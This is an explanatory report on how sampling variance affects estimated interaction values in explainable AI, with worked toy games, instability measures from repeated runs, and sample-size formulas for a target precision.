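# Sampling variance in estimated interaction values, and how many samples a stable explanation needs

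## What interaction values are and why they are estimated from samples

An interaction value measures how much two or more inputs of a model jointly contribute to its output, beyond what each contributes alone. The concept comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players acting in groups produce a common payoff. Researchers in explainable AI apply it to the words of a sentence, the patches of an image or the columns of a table. The exact value is an average over every subset of the remaining inputs. The number of subsets doubles with each additional input, so practitioners usually estimate the average by evaluating the model on a random sample of subsets. Two runs on the same input then give somewhat different estimates, and the size of the difference depends on the model, the input, the estimation method and the number of samples.

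### Players, coalitions and the value function

For example, *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) explains the output of a sentiment model on 50 film review excerpts of 14 words each. The model is a version of the language model DistilBERT that scores reviews between −1 and 1. Each word in an excerpt is a player, so the number of players, n, is 14. A coalition S is a subset of the players, and its value v(S) is the model's score when the words in S stay in the text and the others are masked. When S contains all 14 words, v(S) is the model's ordinary score.

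The method for removing a player depends on the type of data. For photographs, the same researchers divided each image into 14 regions and filled the absent ones with a mean value. For tables, a common practice is to replace an absent entry with a value from background data, a set of reference examples. Each choice produces a different value function v and therefore different exact interaction values, so any statement about sampling variance assumes that v is fixed.

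The best-known summary of a value function is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and which concerns single players. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the output when i joins. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes:

φ(i) = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / [n · C(n − 1, |S|)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. |S| is the number of players in S, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b of a items. The players' Shapley values add up to the score of the full input minus the score of the fully masked input.

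Shapley values do not show how the players combine. Suppose a game has value 1 when three particular players are all present and 0 otherwise, so each of the three has a Shapley value of 1/3. A game in which each of them adds 1/3 independently of the others has the same Shapley values, although its players do not interact.

### From the second difference to the interaction index

To measure the joint effect of players i and j, fix a context, that is, a coalition S drawn from the other n − 2 players. The second difference in that context is

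Δij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

In an invented example, a model scores a review that contains the words "not bad". For one context, it returns 0.1 with neither word, −0.2 with only "not", −0.7 with only "bad" and 0.5 with both. The second difference is 0.5 − (−0.2) − (−0.7) + 0.1 = 1.5. Adding only "not" lowers the score by 0.3 and adding only "bad" lowers it by 0.8, so the separate effects sum to −1.1. Adding both words raises the score by 0.4, which is 1.5 more than that sum.

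A positive second difference indicates synergy in the given context, a negative one indicates redundancy, and zero means the two effects add up. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues illustrate synergy in *shapiq* with latitude and longitude, since a model needs both to determine a location. In the film reviews, Fumagalli and colleagues estimated strongly positive interactions for the pairs "is"/"not" and "not"/"bad" and for the triple "'ll"/"love"/"this".

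The second difference usually changes from one context to the next, and an interaction index averages it over all of them. The Shapley interaction index of a pair uses the weights

I(i, j) = Σ Δij(S) / [(n − 1) · C(n − 2, |S|)]

with the sum over all contexts S. As Gutiérrez, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Calculating the interaction index of a fuzzy measure*, recount, Murofushi and Soneda proposed this index for pairs and Grabisch extended it to larger sets.

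There are C(n − 2, t) contexts of size t, each with weight 1/[(n − 1) · C(n − 2, t)], so the contexts of any one size have a total weight of 1/(n − 1). The pair index is therefore the expected second difference when one draws a context size uniformly from 0 to n − 2 and then draws a context of that size uniformly. In a 14-word review, each size from 0 to 12 has a total weight of 1/13. The empty context is the only one of size 0, so its weight is 1/13, while each of the 924 contexts of size six has a weight of 1/12,012.

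Gutiérrez and colleagues proved that the context can equivalently be described as the set of players who precede j in a random ordering of the n − 1 players other than i. This description makes many calculations easier. Since j is equally likely to be in any of the n − 1 positions, the number of players before it is again uniform from 0 to n − 2.

For a group K of s players (s is the order of the interaction), the second difference generalizes to an alternating sum over the subsets W of K:

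ΔK(S) = Σ (−1)^(s − |W|) · v(S ∪ W)

and the Shapley interaction index of the group is

I(K) = Σ ΔK(S) / [(n − s + 1) · C(n − s, |S|)]

where S runs over the coalitions without any member of K. Setting s = 1 gives the Shapley value, and s = 2 gives the pair index. The context size is uniform at every order, now from 0 to n − s. One difference takes 2^s evaluations of the value function, four for a pair and eight for a triple.

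Three other indices appear in the literature on sampling. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight, 1/2^(n − s), so most of the weight falls on medium-sized contexts. The Shapley-Taylor index makes the values of all orders up to a chosen maximum add up to the model's output, and assigns the effects of larger groups to that maximum order. The faithful Shapley index consists of the coefficients of a weighted least-squares fit to v, using interactions up to a chosen order.

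Many programs also report n-Shapley values (k-SII in some papers), which rearrange the Shapley interaction index so that its values add up to the output. At the highest order, they equal the Shapley interaction index. For groups of that order, all of these indices are weighted averages of the same differences ΔK(S), so their estimates can vary for the same reason, though not by the same amount.

### The cost of an exact value

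Computing the exact interaction of a single pair requires evaluating all 2^n coalitions, because the pair has 2^(n − 2) contexts, each context takes four evaluations, and no coalition occurs twice. The same coalition values can then be used to compute the interactions of every other pair and every higher order without calling the model again. The times below assume 10 milliseconds per evaluation.

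| Players n | Coalitions 2^n | Time at 10 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 41 seconds |
| 14 | 16,384 | under 3 minutes |
| 16 | 65,536 | 11 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.9 hours |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 124 days |

When the value function averages the model's output over 100 background examples, each evaluation takes 100 model calls. In applications that retrain a model for every coalition, even 12 players may be too many.

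The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends computing Shapley values exactly whenever the available compute allows it. The same advice applies to interaction values, because both are calculated from the same table of coalition values. For their benchmark collection, Muschalik and colleagues evaluated every coalition in all games with up to 16 players and judged that doing so for larger games would take too much computation.

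Existing programs for the faithful Shapley index needed memory that grows as 4^n. In the comparison in *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the competing programs failed at 20 players, while the paper's algorithm finished in under 10 seconds. However, the algorithm needs the complete table of about a million coalition values as input, and filling that table takes hours with a slow model.

A sensible rule is to enumerate all coalitions for up to roughly 16 players, or up to 20 if the model is fast. If the value function is deterministic, enumeration has no sampling variance, so a second run returns the same number.

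Some models allow exact interaction values to be computed without enumeration. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that computes an interaction in an ensemble of decision trees from one pass over the leaves, in time proportional to the number of nodes. No such shortcut exists for a transformer that reads a 30-word sentence, so one has to sample within a fixed budget, which is the number of value-function evaluations a run may use.

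### Two small games

The behaviour of sampled estimates is easy to follow in two games whose exact interaction values are known. Both are what Fumagalli and colleagues call sum of unanimity models, in which each term adds a fixed amount to the game's value when all members of a certain set are present. They used such models with 30 players as test cases because a formula gives the exact interactions even when there are too many subsets of players to enumerate.

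Game A has a single term, which equals 1 when players i, j and k are all present and 0 otherwise. An example is a classifier that reacts only to the complete phrase "'ll love this". For the pair (i, j), three of the four parts of the second difference are always zero because they lack i, j or both. The remaining part, v(S ∪ {i, j}), equals 1 if k is in the context S and 0 otherwise. In a random order of the players other than i, k precedes j half of the time, so the second difference is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its mean over contexts, which is the interaction, is therefore 0.5, its variance is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.5.

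The interaction of 0.5 in Game A is the midpoint between two kinds of context, and no single context has that value. A sampled estimate varies because a run may draw more of one kind than of the other. For the triple (i, j, k), the difference equals 1 in every context, so a single sampled context gives the exact answer. Gutiérrez and colleagues likewise state that one sample is enough for a pair if its second difference is constant over contexts. Sampling variance thus arises because an interaction varies with its context, and even a strong interaction has no sampling variance if it is the same in every context.

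Game B adds a second term with the opposite sign. Its value is 1 when i, j and k are present without l, −0.8 when i, j and l are present without k, and 0.2 when all four are present. The second difference of (i, j) now depends on both k and l. In a random order, each of j, k and l is equally likely to come last among the three, so k and l both precede j with probability 1/3. Each is also equally likely to come first, so neither k nor l precedes j with probability 1/3. The orders k, j, l and l, j, k each have probability 1/6.

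| Which of k and l are in the context | Probability | Second difference of (i, j) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Only k | 1/6 | 1 |
| Only l | 1/6 | −0.8 |
| Neither | 1/3 | 0 |

The interaction is the mean of the last column:

0.2/3 + 1/6 − 0.8/6 = 0.1

The mean of the squares is

0.04/3 + 1/6 + 0.64/6 = 0.2867

and subtracting 0.1² leaves a variance of 0.2767, or a standard deviation of 0.526.

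These figures hold for any number of players, because adding players who never affect the payoff doesn't change the relative order of j, k and l. Going from 12 players to 30 multiplies the number of coalitions to enumerate by about 260,000 but doesn't change the spread of the second differences. This is the main reason to sample, although real models tend to involve more players in each interaction than these games do, and some estimators become noisier as the number of players grows.

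The choice of index can change the interaction value or the variance. Under the Banzhaf weights, k and l enter the context independently with probability 1/2 each. The interaction in Game B is still 0.1, but the variance rises to 0.41 because the two opposing terms occur together, and so cancel, less often. For Game A, the Shapley-Taylor index with maximum order 2 gives the pair 1/3 instead of 0.5 because its weights favour small contexts, which are less likely to contain k.

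### Sampling variance, bias and total error

The simplest estimator draws contexts at random as described above and averages their second differences. If a run draws m contexts independently, the sampling variance of the estimate is the variance of the second differences across contexts divided by m, a result that Gutiérrez and colleagues give for the pair index. With 100 contexts, which take 400 evaluations, the standard error (the square root of the sampling variance) is 0.05 for Game A and 0.053 for Game B. That is a tenth of the interaction value in Game A and more than half of it in Game B.

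Such an average is unbiased, which means that over many runs its mean equals the exact value. Some other estimators are biased. For example, Thies and colleagues fit a simpler model, built from decision trees, to the sampled evaluations and compute its interactions exactly. If the fit is imperfect, these interactions differ from the original model's even on average. Thies and colleagues can add a sampled correction for the difference, but the correction has its own sampling variance, which may outweigh the bias it removes.

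The usual measure of total error, the mean squared error, combines both components:

mean squared error = sampling variance + bias²

Sampling variance, bias and mean squared error need separate names because an estimator can give the same result on every rerun and still be wrong. For example, an estimator for Game B that always returns 0 has zero sampling variance, but its bias is −0.1 and its mean squared error is 0.01. An unbiased average over 28 random contexts has almost the same mean squared error, 0.0099, all of it from sampling variance. Rerunning both estimators would reveal only the second one's error.

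## Measuring instability by repeating the run

The variance of the second differences is known exactly in the two small games above, but not in advance for a real model. The most direct way to measure how much the estimates vary is to run the estimator several times and compare the results. This works for any estimator, whether it averages second differences or fits a surrogate model, because it uses only the final estimates.

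### The repeat-run procedure

Instability can be measured by running the estimator R times with different random seeds, while keeping the model, the input, the masking method, the background data, the estimator's settings and the budget fixed. Storing every interaction estimate gives a table with one row per run and one column per interaction. A 14-word review has 91 pairs, so ten runs give a table of 10 rows and 91 columns.

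The runs have to be independent. JCGM (2008), the committee behind the standard international guide to measurement uncertainty, tells experimenters to ask first how far their repeats are completely independent repetitions of the whole procedure. If the procedure includes zeroing an instrument, for example, they should zero it again for every repeat. For an interaction estimate, each run has to make every random choice afresh, including the choice of coalitions and any random split of the data for fitting a surrogate.

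If a program uses a fixed default seed, every run returns identical estimates and the apparent variance is zero. If it adds new coalitions to those from the previous run, the runs share samples, and the differences between their estimates understate the variance. Runs can safely reuse stored coalition values if the value function is deterministic and each run draws its own coalitions.

A model on a remote server may also change between runs if its operator updates it. JCGM suggest checking for such drift by comparing the mean of the first half of the repeats with the mean of the second half.

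Repeating the run R times multiplies the number of evaluations by R. On a 14-word review, ten runs of 2,000 evaluations take 20,000, while the exact calculation takes 2^14 = 16,384. Comparing R times the budget with 2^n before starting shows whether the exact calculation would take fewer evaluations. Averaging the runs also improves the estimate. If the estimator averages independent contexts, the mean of ten runs is as precise as a single run with ten times the budget.

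### Three measures of spread

Let x₁, …, x_R be the estimates of one interaction and x̄ their mean. The standard deviation over runs is

s = √[ Σ (x_r − x̄)² / (R − 1) ]

The standard deviation across the R runs, s, estimates the standard error of a single run. The mean of all R runs has a smaller standard error, s/√R. The standard error to report is therefore s for the result of one run and s/√R for the mean.

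The coefficient of variation expresses the standard deviation as a fraction of the estimate:

coefficient of variation = s / |x̄|

The instability ratio compares runs two at a time:

instability ratio = (mean of |x_u − x_v| over all pairs of different runs) / (mean of |x_r| over all runs)

Suppose five runs on Game A, with 100 contexts each, return 0.46, 0.55, 0.49, 0.58 and 0.42. Their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation s is 0.065, so the coefficient of variation is 0.13. The ten absolute differences between pairs of runs average 0.082, which gives an instability ratio of 0.16. The exact standard error in this game is 0.05, so s is 30% too high, which is a normal error with only five runs.

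All three measures describe how much the estimates of one interaction differ between runs. They don't show whether two runs rank the pairs in the same order, and comparing runs cannot reveal an error that all runs share.

### How many repeats are enough

A standard deviation from a few runs is itself a noisy estimate. For normally distributed results, JCGM give its relative uncertainty as approximately

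1 / √[2(R − 1)]

which is 24% for 10 runs and 13% for 30. The second column of the table lists the exact values from the guide. The third column follows from the chi-squared distribution and gives a 95% range for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one.

| Runs R | Relative uncertainty of s | 95% range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 0.45 to 32 times s |
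| 5 | 36% | 0.60 to 2.9 times s |
| 10 | 24% | 0.69 to 1.8 times s |
| 20 | 16% | 0.76 to 1.5 times s |
| 30 | 13% | 0.80 to 1.3 times s |
| 50 | 10% | 0.84 to 1.2 times s |

Two runs can reveal severe instability, but their agreement is very little evidence of stability. Ten runs give the right order of magnitude for the variance. Thirty or more runs make sense when a decision depends on which side of a threshold the result falls.

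Ten runs produce 45 pairwise differences, but they reuse the same ten estimates, so the instability ratio is no more certain than the standard deviation s. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference*, report that the mean pairwise difference is 98% as efficient as the standard deviation for normal data in large samples, so the two measures need almost the same number of runs. An instability ratio of 0.08 from ten runs does not establish that the true ratio is below 0.1.

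The same noise makes it hard to pick out the least stable pairs. Even if all 91 pairs of a review had the same true standard error and independent errors, the largest of the 91 standard errors measured from ten runs would typically be about three times the smallest. Averaging the variances s² over the pairs and taking the square root gives a better estimate of an explanation's typical noise level.

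The figures in the table can be far too optimistic when an interaction depends on rare contexts. Consider a pair whose second difference is 1 when ten particular other players are all present and 0 otherwise. Under Banzhaf weights, all ten are present in one context out of 1,024. There is a 38% chance that ten runs of 100 contexts each will all return exactly 0, in which case s is also 0, although the true standard error is about three times the interaction. Under Shapley interaction index weights, the ten players are all present with probability 1/11, so nearly every run of 100 contexts includes some contexts with all ten.

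### What a given ratio means

An estimate that averages many independent contexts has an approximately normal distribution, even if each second difference can only be 0 or 1. Let θ be the exact interaction and σ the standard error of one run, and assume that the estimator is unbiased. The difference between two runs then has mean 0 and standard deviation √2·σ. The mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Hence

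mean of |x_u − x_v| = √2 · √(2/π) · σ = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

If θ is several times larger than σ, nearly all estimates have the same sign and their mean absolute value is close to |θ|. This gives

instability ratio ≈ 1.13 · σ/|θ|

At a ratio of 0.1, the standard error is 8.9% of the interaction, so a 95% interval (±1.96σ) extends about 17% to either side. For an estimate of 0.60, the interval is about 0.50 to 0.70.

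The approximation fails for weak interactions because the estimates then take both signs, and the denominator averages their absolute values. If the exact interaction is zero, the mean absolute estimate is 0.80σ and the ratio is 1.13/0.80, or √2 ≈ 1.41. The standard error cancels out, so the ratio stays at 1.41 however many samples each run uses. The table shows the cases in between.

| Interaction divided by standard error | Instability ratio | 95% interval around the interaction |
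|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | no relative width |
| 1 | 0.97 | ±196% |
| 2 | 0.56 | ±98% |
| 5 | 0.23 | ±39% |
| 11.3 | 0.10 | ±17% |

With 100 contexts, the ratio is 0.11 for Game A and 0.59 for Game B. The standard errors are almost equal, and the ratios differ because the interaction in Game B is a fifth as large as in Game A.

The coefficient of variation approaches σ/|θ| as the number of runs grows, so for strong interactions it is about 11% smaller than the instability ratio. The two measures differ much more for an interaction of zero, because the mean x̄ in the coefficient's denominator moves closer to zero as runs accumulate. The coefficient then has no upper limit, and its median is about 4.5 with 10 runs and about 10 with 50 runs.

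A high value of either measure can therefore mean that the interaction is negligible and well measured. If a model's score runs from −1 to 1 and a pair has an interaction of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.002, the instability ratio is above 1, but the interaction is clearly negligible. For weak interactions, the standard deviation in units of the model's output is more useful.

### Published curves of instability against sample number

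Several papers have repeated their estimates with different numbers of samples and plotted the results. These results are hard to compare because the papers define a sample differently and measure the stability of different scores.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) measured the stability of pair interactions in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, a study of dropout, which randomly switches off units of a neural network during training. For each image, they averaged the absolute interactions |I(i, j)| over pairs of inputs, repeated the calculation with new random samples and computed the instability ratio of that average. They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-11, and averaged the ratios over 10 images. The ratio fell as the number of samples rose and was below 0.1 with more than 500 samples, so they adopted 500 as their standard.

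A sample here most naturally means one context for one pair, which takes four evaluations. On that reading, 500 samples take 2,000 evaluations per pair, and 100 pairs need 200,000 if they share no evaluations. Zhang and colleagues write that they used 500 samples in all other experiments, but they give 100 samples per pair of neighbouring regions when describing the interaction maps for face photographs. If the standard error falls with the square root of the number of samples, it is 2.2 times as large at 100 samples as at 500.

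Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ran the corresponding experiment for Shapley values in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, a paper on the choice of replacement values for absent inputs. They computed an instability ratio for each input variable from its signed Shapley value, then averaged the ratios over all variables in 20 inputs. With more than 1,000 samples, the average was usually below 0.1 for every type of replacement value they compared.

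For fixed replacement values, Ren and colleagues used a sampling method that Castro and colleagues published in 2009. The method draws random orderings of the players and records how much the output changes as each player joins. One ordering of n players takes about n evaluations and gives one marginal contribution for every player. If each sample is one ordering, 1,000 samples for an image divided into 64 regions require about 64,000 evaluations.

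The thresholds of 500 and 1,000 do not show that interactions need fewer samples than Shapley values. A single interaction estimate from Zhang and colleagues can be much less stable than the average over an image, whereas Ren and colleagues measured each variable's instability before averaging. Their average is also sensitive to weak variables. A variable whose positive and negative contributions cancel exactly has a ratio of 1.41 at every sample size, so the average can fall below 0.1 only if fewer than about 7% of the variables are like this. Ren and colleagues' procedure works unchanged for interactions, but their threshold of 1,000 applies only to Shapley values.

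The most detailed data on individual model types come from Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, which introduces an interaction score called G4 for tabular data. To compute it, Oh replaces feature i, feature j or both with random values from the background data:

G4(i, j) = f(x) − mean f(i and j replaced) − G1(i) − G1(j)

where f(x) is the prediction for the original input and G1(i) = f(x) − mean f(i replaced). Expanding the formula gives the second difference in the one context that contains all the other players, with its sign reversed. G4 therefore involves no average over contexts, and a sample is a random replacement from the background data instead of a coalition.

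Oh measured the coefficient of variation over 50 runs, on six data sets and several types of model, and set 10% as the limit for a stable score. With 10 samples, the coefficient averaged between 40% and 60%. With about 100 samples, it was often below 10%. Support vector machines and simple neural networks had very low coefficients, while TabNet, a more complex neural network for tables, needed 200 or more samples to reach about 5%. In most cases, the mean score changed by less than 5% between 100 and 500 samples, and Oh chose 100 for the main experiments.

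Oh also reports that the coefficient fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. At that rate, a coefficient of 0.4 to 0.6 with 10 samples falls to 0.13 to 0.19 with 100. Only a coefficient that starts below about 0.32 would fall below 0.1 (10%) with 100 samples, so 100 samples are probably too few for an average case. The differences between model types are likely to matter for coalition sampling too, although Oh's experiment does not test this. The figure of 100 cannot be used to infer how many coalitions are needed to estimate the Shapley interaction index.

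The standard deviation across runs can also fall without the estimates approaching the exact value. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) tracks the standard deviation of Shapley estimates as the sample size rises from 2 to 200 in steps of 2. On a smaller data set, where enumeration is feasible, it also measures the mean squared error against exact values. One of the methods it tests, Owen sampling, includes each player with probability q and averages the results over a grid of values of q. The estimates converge to the exact Shapley values only if both the number of grid points and the number of samples at each point increase. With a fixed coarse grid, more samples at each point would reduce the standard deviation toward zero but would not remove the error from the grid.

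### Why averages of absolute values look stable

An average of absolute interactions, the score that Zhang and colleagues used, can have a low instability ratio even when the individual estimates are pure noise. The following calculation, which is original to this report, assumes 100 pairs whose exact interactions are all zero. The errors in their estimates are normal, with the same standard error σ, and independent between pairs and between runs.

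Taking the absolute value of an estimate x removes its sign, so positive and negative errors no longer cancel. The absolute value has

mean = √(2/π) · σ ≈ 0.798σ

standard deviation = √(1 − 2/π) · σ ≈ 0.603σ

The average over 100 independent pairs has the same mean, 0.798σ, but its standard deviation is ten times smaller, 0.0603σ. The distribution of this average is close to normal, so two runs differ by 1.13 × 0.0603σ ≈ 0.068σ on average. The instability ratio is therefore

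0.068σ / 0.798σ ≈ 0.085

The standard error cancels again, so the ratio is 0.085 whether each run uses 10 samples per pair or 10,000. This is below a threshold of 0.1, so the result passes even though every exact interaction is zero. For M independent pairs, the ratio is about 0.85/√M, which is below 0.1 for 73 pairs or more.

This result assumes that the errors in the estimates are independent. Many estimators use the same coalitions for all pairs, which can correlate the errors across pairs. In the extreme case where all 100 estimates have identical errors, averaging doesn't help and the ratio is 0.83. The ratio for a real explanation lies between 0.83 and the value for independent errors.

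A similar problem arises when the interactions are real but poorly measured. If each of the 100 pairs has a true interaction equal to one standard error, the estimate for a single pair has the wrong sign 16% of the time, and its instability ratio is 0.97. But the average of the absolute values across all pairs has a ratio of about 0.08.

The interpretation of the AlexNet and VGG-11 experiment depends heavily on the number of pairs in each average. Zhang and colleagues mention 100 pairs in 10 images, which could mean 100 per image or 10 per image. With 10 independent pairs, pure noise gives a ratio of about 0.27, so a value below 0.1 would rule out pure noise. Even then, a ratio of 0.1 for the average is compatible with an interval of about ±55% for each pair. With 100 independent pairs, a value below 0.1 would be almost uninformative by itself.

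The shape of their curve is better evidence. Pure noise produces a flat line, but the measured ratio fell as the number of samples increased, as expected if the networks contain real interactions that become distinguishable from noise. The experiment therefore supports using 500 samples to estimate the average strength in an image, which is what Zhang and colleagues needed, but not to make claims about one particular pair.

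Taking absolute values also biases the average upwards. If the exact interaction is zero and the second differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean absolute estimate is 0.04 with 100 contexts and 0.018 with 500. An interaction equal to one standard error is overestimated by 17% on average, and one equal to two standard errors by about 1%. Average interaction strengths estimated from different numbers of contexts are therefore not comparable without a correction. Using the same number of contexts does not fully solve the problem, because a network whose second differences vary more between contexts will appear to have stronger interactions.

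Repeated runs can reduce or remove the upward bias that noise adds to estimates of interaction magnitude. Averaging the signed estimates over R runs before taking the absolute value reduces the standard error by a factor of √R, and for an interaction of zero it reduces the bias by the same factor. Another method is to multiply a pair's estimates from two independent runs. If the estimator is unbiased, the expected product is θ², so the average product over many pairs estimates the mean squared interaction without upward bias. For 100 pairs of pure noise, the products are positive about as often as negative, and their average is close to zero.

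## Calculating how many samples a target precision needs

Repeated runs measure the noise for the number of contexts already sampled. Choosing that number in advance requires a formula that relates it to the size of the error. The formulas below apply to the simplest estimator, which draws contexts independently and averages their second differences.

### The square-root law

Let Y₁, …, Y_m be the second differences of a pair in m independent contexts. Their mean over all contexts is the exact interaction θ. Let τ² be their variance over contexts, which is 0.25 in Game A and 0.277 in Game B. Each Y has mean θ, so their average also has mean θ and the estimator is unbiased. The variances of independent quantities add up, and dividing a sum by m divides its variance by m²:

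sampling variance = (τ² + … + τ²) / m² = m · τ² / m² = τ² / m

The standard error is therefore τ/√m. Halving it requires four times as many samples, and getting one more correct decimal place requires 100 times as many.

Gutiérrez and colleagues prove both properties for an algorithm that draws random orderings of all players and computes a second difference for every pair of neighbours in each ordering. Here m is the number of orderings in which a given pair are neighbours. They tested the algorithm on four 100-player games whose exact interactions they could calculate by formula. As the average number of samples per pair rose from 1,000 to 10 million, the average error fell by a factor of 84 to 112, depending on the game. The square-root law predicts a factor of 100.

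The law also holds, at least as an upper bound, for some estimators that make more use of each evaluation. Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) prove in *SVARM-IQ* that, for interactions of any order, the mean squared error of their unbiased estimator is at most a constant divided by the sampling budget. Thies and colleagues derive a variance bound of the same form for reused coalitions, with a constant that grows with the interaction order.

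### Three sample-size formulas

A target precision consists of two numbers, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The aim is to choose m so that the estimate differs from the exact interaction value by more than ε with probability at most δ. In the examples below, ε is 0.05 and δ is 5%.

The first formula assumes that the average is normally distributed, which the central limit theorem justifies for large m. A normal variable stays within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so 1.96 · τ/√m must not exceed ε. Solving for m gives the sample size that Gutiérrez and colleagues state for the interaction index:

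m ≥ z² · τ² / ε²

where z is 1.96 for 95% and 3.29 for 99.9%.

The second formula uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance. It limits the probability of an error of ε or more to the variance of the estimate divided by ε². With a variance of τ²/m, this gives

m ≥ τ² / (δ · ε²)

The third formula requires the range r, the difference between the largest and smallest possible second difference, but not the variance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the failure probability to 2 · exp(−2mε²/r²), and solving for m gives

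m ≥ ln(2/δ) · r² / (2ε²)

*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) derived the Chebyshev and Hoeffding sample sizes for Shapley values. The derivations use only the independence of the sampled marginal contributions and their variance or range, so the same formulas apply to interactions, with second differences in place of marginal contributions. The second difference is 0 or 1 in Game A, a range of 1, and runs from −0.8 to 1 in Game B, a range of 1.8.

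| Formula | Required knowledge | Contexts, Game A | Contexts, Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | variance; m large enough | about 384 | about 425 |
| Chebyshev | variance | 2,000 | 2,214 |
| Hoeffding | range | 738 | 2,391 |

Each context takes four evaluations, so Game A needs 1,536 evaluations by the first formula and 8,000 by the second. None of the formulas includes the number of players. In a game with 12 players, a pair has only 1,024 contexts, and evaluating all of them would take less computation than the 2,000 random draws that Chebyshev's inequality requires.

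The two inequalities are conservative because they must hold even for the worst distribution with the given variance or range. With 738 contexts, the actual failure probability in Game A is about 0.7% instead of 5%, and with 2,000 it is about 8 in a million. Hoeffding's formula gives a larger sample size than Chebyshev's in Game B because the extreme values are far apart but most contexts give values in between.

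The formulas' results differ more at a stricter confidence level. At 99.9%, Game A needs about 1,083 contexts by the normal approximation, 1,521 by Hoeffding's inequality and 100,000 by Chebyshev's. Chebyshev's formula is rarely a good choice when the range is known.

### Replacing an unknown variance by the range

The variance τ² is usually unknown before sampling. Gutiérrez and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. Among all variables confined to an interval of length r, the variance is largest when the variable takes each of the two end values half of the time. It then lies r/2 from its mean every time, so

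τ² ≤ r² / 4

Game A's variance equals this bound, so the normal formula still gives 384 contexts. In Game B, the bound is 0.81, almost three times the true variance, so the required number of contexts rises from 425 to about 1,245.

Inserting the bound into the formula for the error gives the standard result that the error stays below

z · r / (2√m) = √[ (z²/m) · (r²/4) ]

with probability of about 1 − δ. At least one electronic copy of the article by Gutiérrez and colleagues shows a plus sign between the two factors under the root. A sum cannot be right, because it would never fall below r/2 however many samples one drew. The same line also limits the probability of a larger error to 1 − α, where α is their symbol for the failure probability, and the limit should be α. The theoretical errors in the article's tables fit the product. For a range of 0.1, 1,000 samples and 99.9% confidence,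 the product gives 0.0052, and the table has 5.20 in units of 0.001.

The second correction to the tables is that the observed errors for that game should be read in units of 0.0001. The game's exact variance implies an average error of 0.00018, which agrees with the listed average of 1.82 only if that is the unit. The largest observed error was therefore about 0.0008, well below the theoretical limit of 0.0052, although the tables list them as 8.08 and 5.20.

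The gap between 0.0008 and 0.0052 also shows that a sample size based on the range can be much larger than necessary. In this game, all 100 players are interchangeable, and the second difference is 0.05 for contexts of size 39, −0.05 for contexts of size 59 and 0 for all others. Its variance is about one fiftieth of r²/4, so the bound gives a sample size about 50 times too large.

For a real model, the only range known in advance usually comes from the limits of the model's output. If the output is a probability between 0 and 1, a second difference adds two terms and subtracts two, so it lies between −2 and 2 and r is 4. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 11,805 contexts, or 47,220 evaluations, for an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence. A single player's marginal contribution has a range of 2 and needs 5,904 evaluations, while a triple has a range of 8 and needs 377,744. Each additional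 order doubles the range, which quadruples the number of contexts, and also doubles the evaluations per context, so the number of evaluations needed for the guarantee rises eightfold.

Taking the range from the sampled second differences would give smaller numbers, but the inequality would no longer guarantee anything, because contexts outside the sample may have more extreme second differences.

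### Relative precision

Suppose the error must be at most 10% of the exact interaction in both games. The tolerance stays at 0.05 for Game A, whose interaction is 0.5, and shrinks to 0.01 for Game B, whose interaction is 0.1. Game A still needs about 384 contexts by the normal formula, and Game B needs about 10,630.

Writing the tolerance as a fraction ρ of the interaction, ε = ρ|θ|, shows where the difference comes from:

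m ≥ (z/ρ)² · (τ/|θ|)²

The number of contexts needed depends on τ/|θ|, the ratio of the spread to the size of the interaction, which is 1 in Game A and 5.3 in Game B. The table also gives the number of contexts needed to bring the instability ratio down to 0.1. The instability ratio is approximately 1.13 times the standard error divided by |θ|, so that number is about 127 · (τ/|θ|)².

| Spread divided by interaction | Contexts for 10% error at 95% | Contexts for an instability ratio of 0.1 |
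|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 32 |
| 1 (Game A) | 384 | 127 |
| 2 | 1,537 | 509 |
| 5.3 (Game B) | 10,630 | 3,520 |
| 10 | 38,400 | 12,700 |
| 50 | 960,000 | 318,000 |

No fixed number of samples can therefore suit all interactions. Zhang and colleagues used 500 contexts per pair in their dropout study. With that many, a pair reaches an instability ratio of 0.1 only if the standard deviation of its second differences is at most about twice the size of its interaction. Weak pairs in the same explanation can far exceed that limit.

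Relative precision is easier to guarantee when the target cannot be close to zero. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems*, a 2017 paper on dividing credit in Italy's national research assessment, adapts Maleki and colleagues' Hoeffding formula to relative error by inserting a known lower bound on each Shapley value. Its calculations came within 5% of the correct values in hours. This approach seldom works for interactions, which can be positive, negative or zero and rarely have a known lower bound on their size.

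Without such a bound, one has to measure the error against the estimate instead of the exact value. Wu and Kawai (2025) note in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* that this changes the relative error only slightly. An error of at most 10% of the estimate is at most 11.1% of the exact value. They also warn that a relative rule can end a run too early if the estimated mean happens to be too large compared with the estimated variance.

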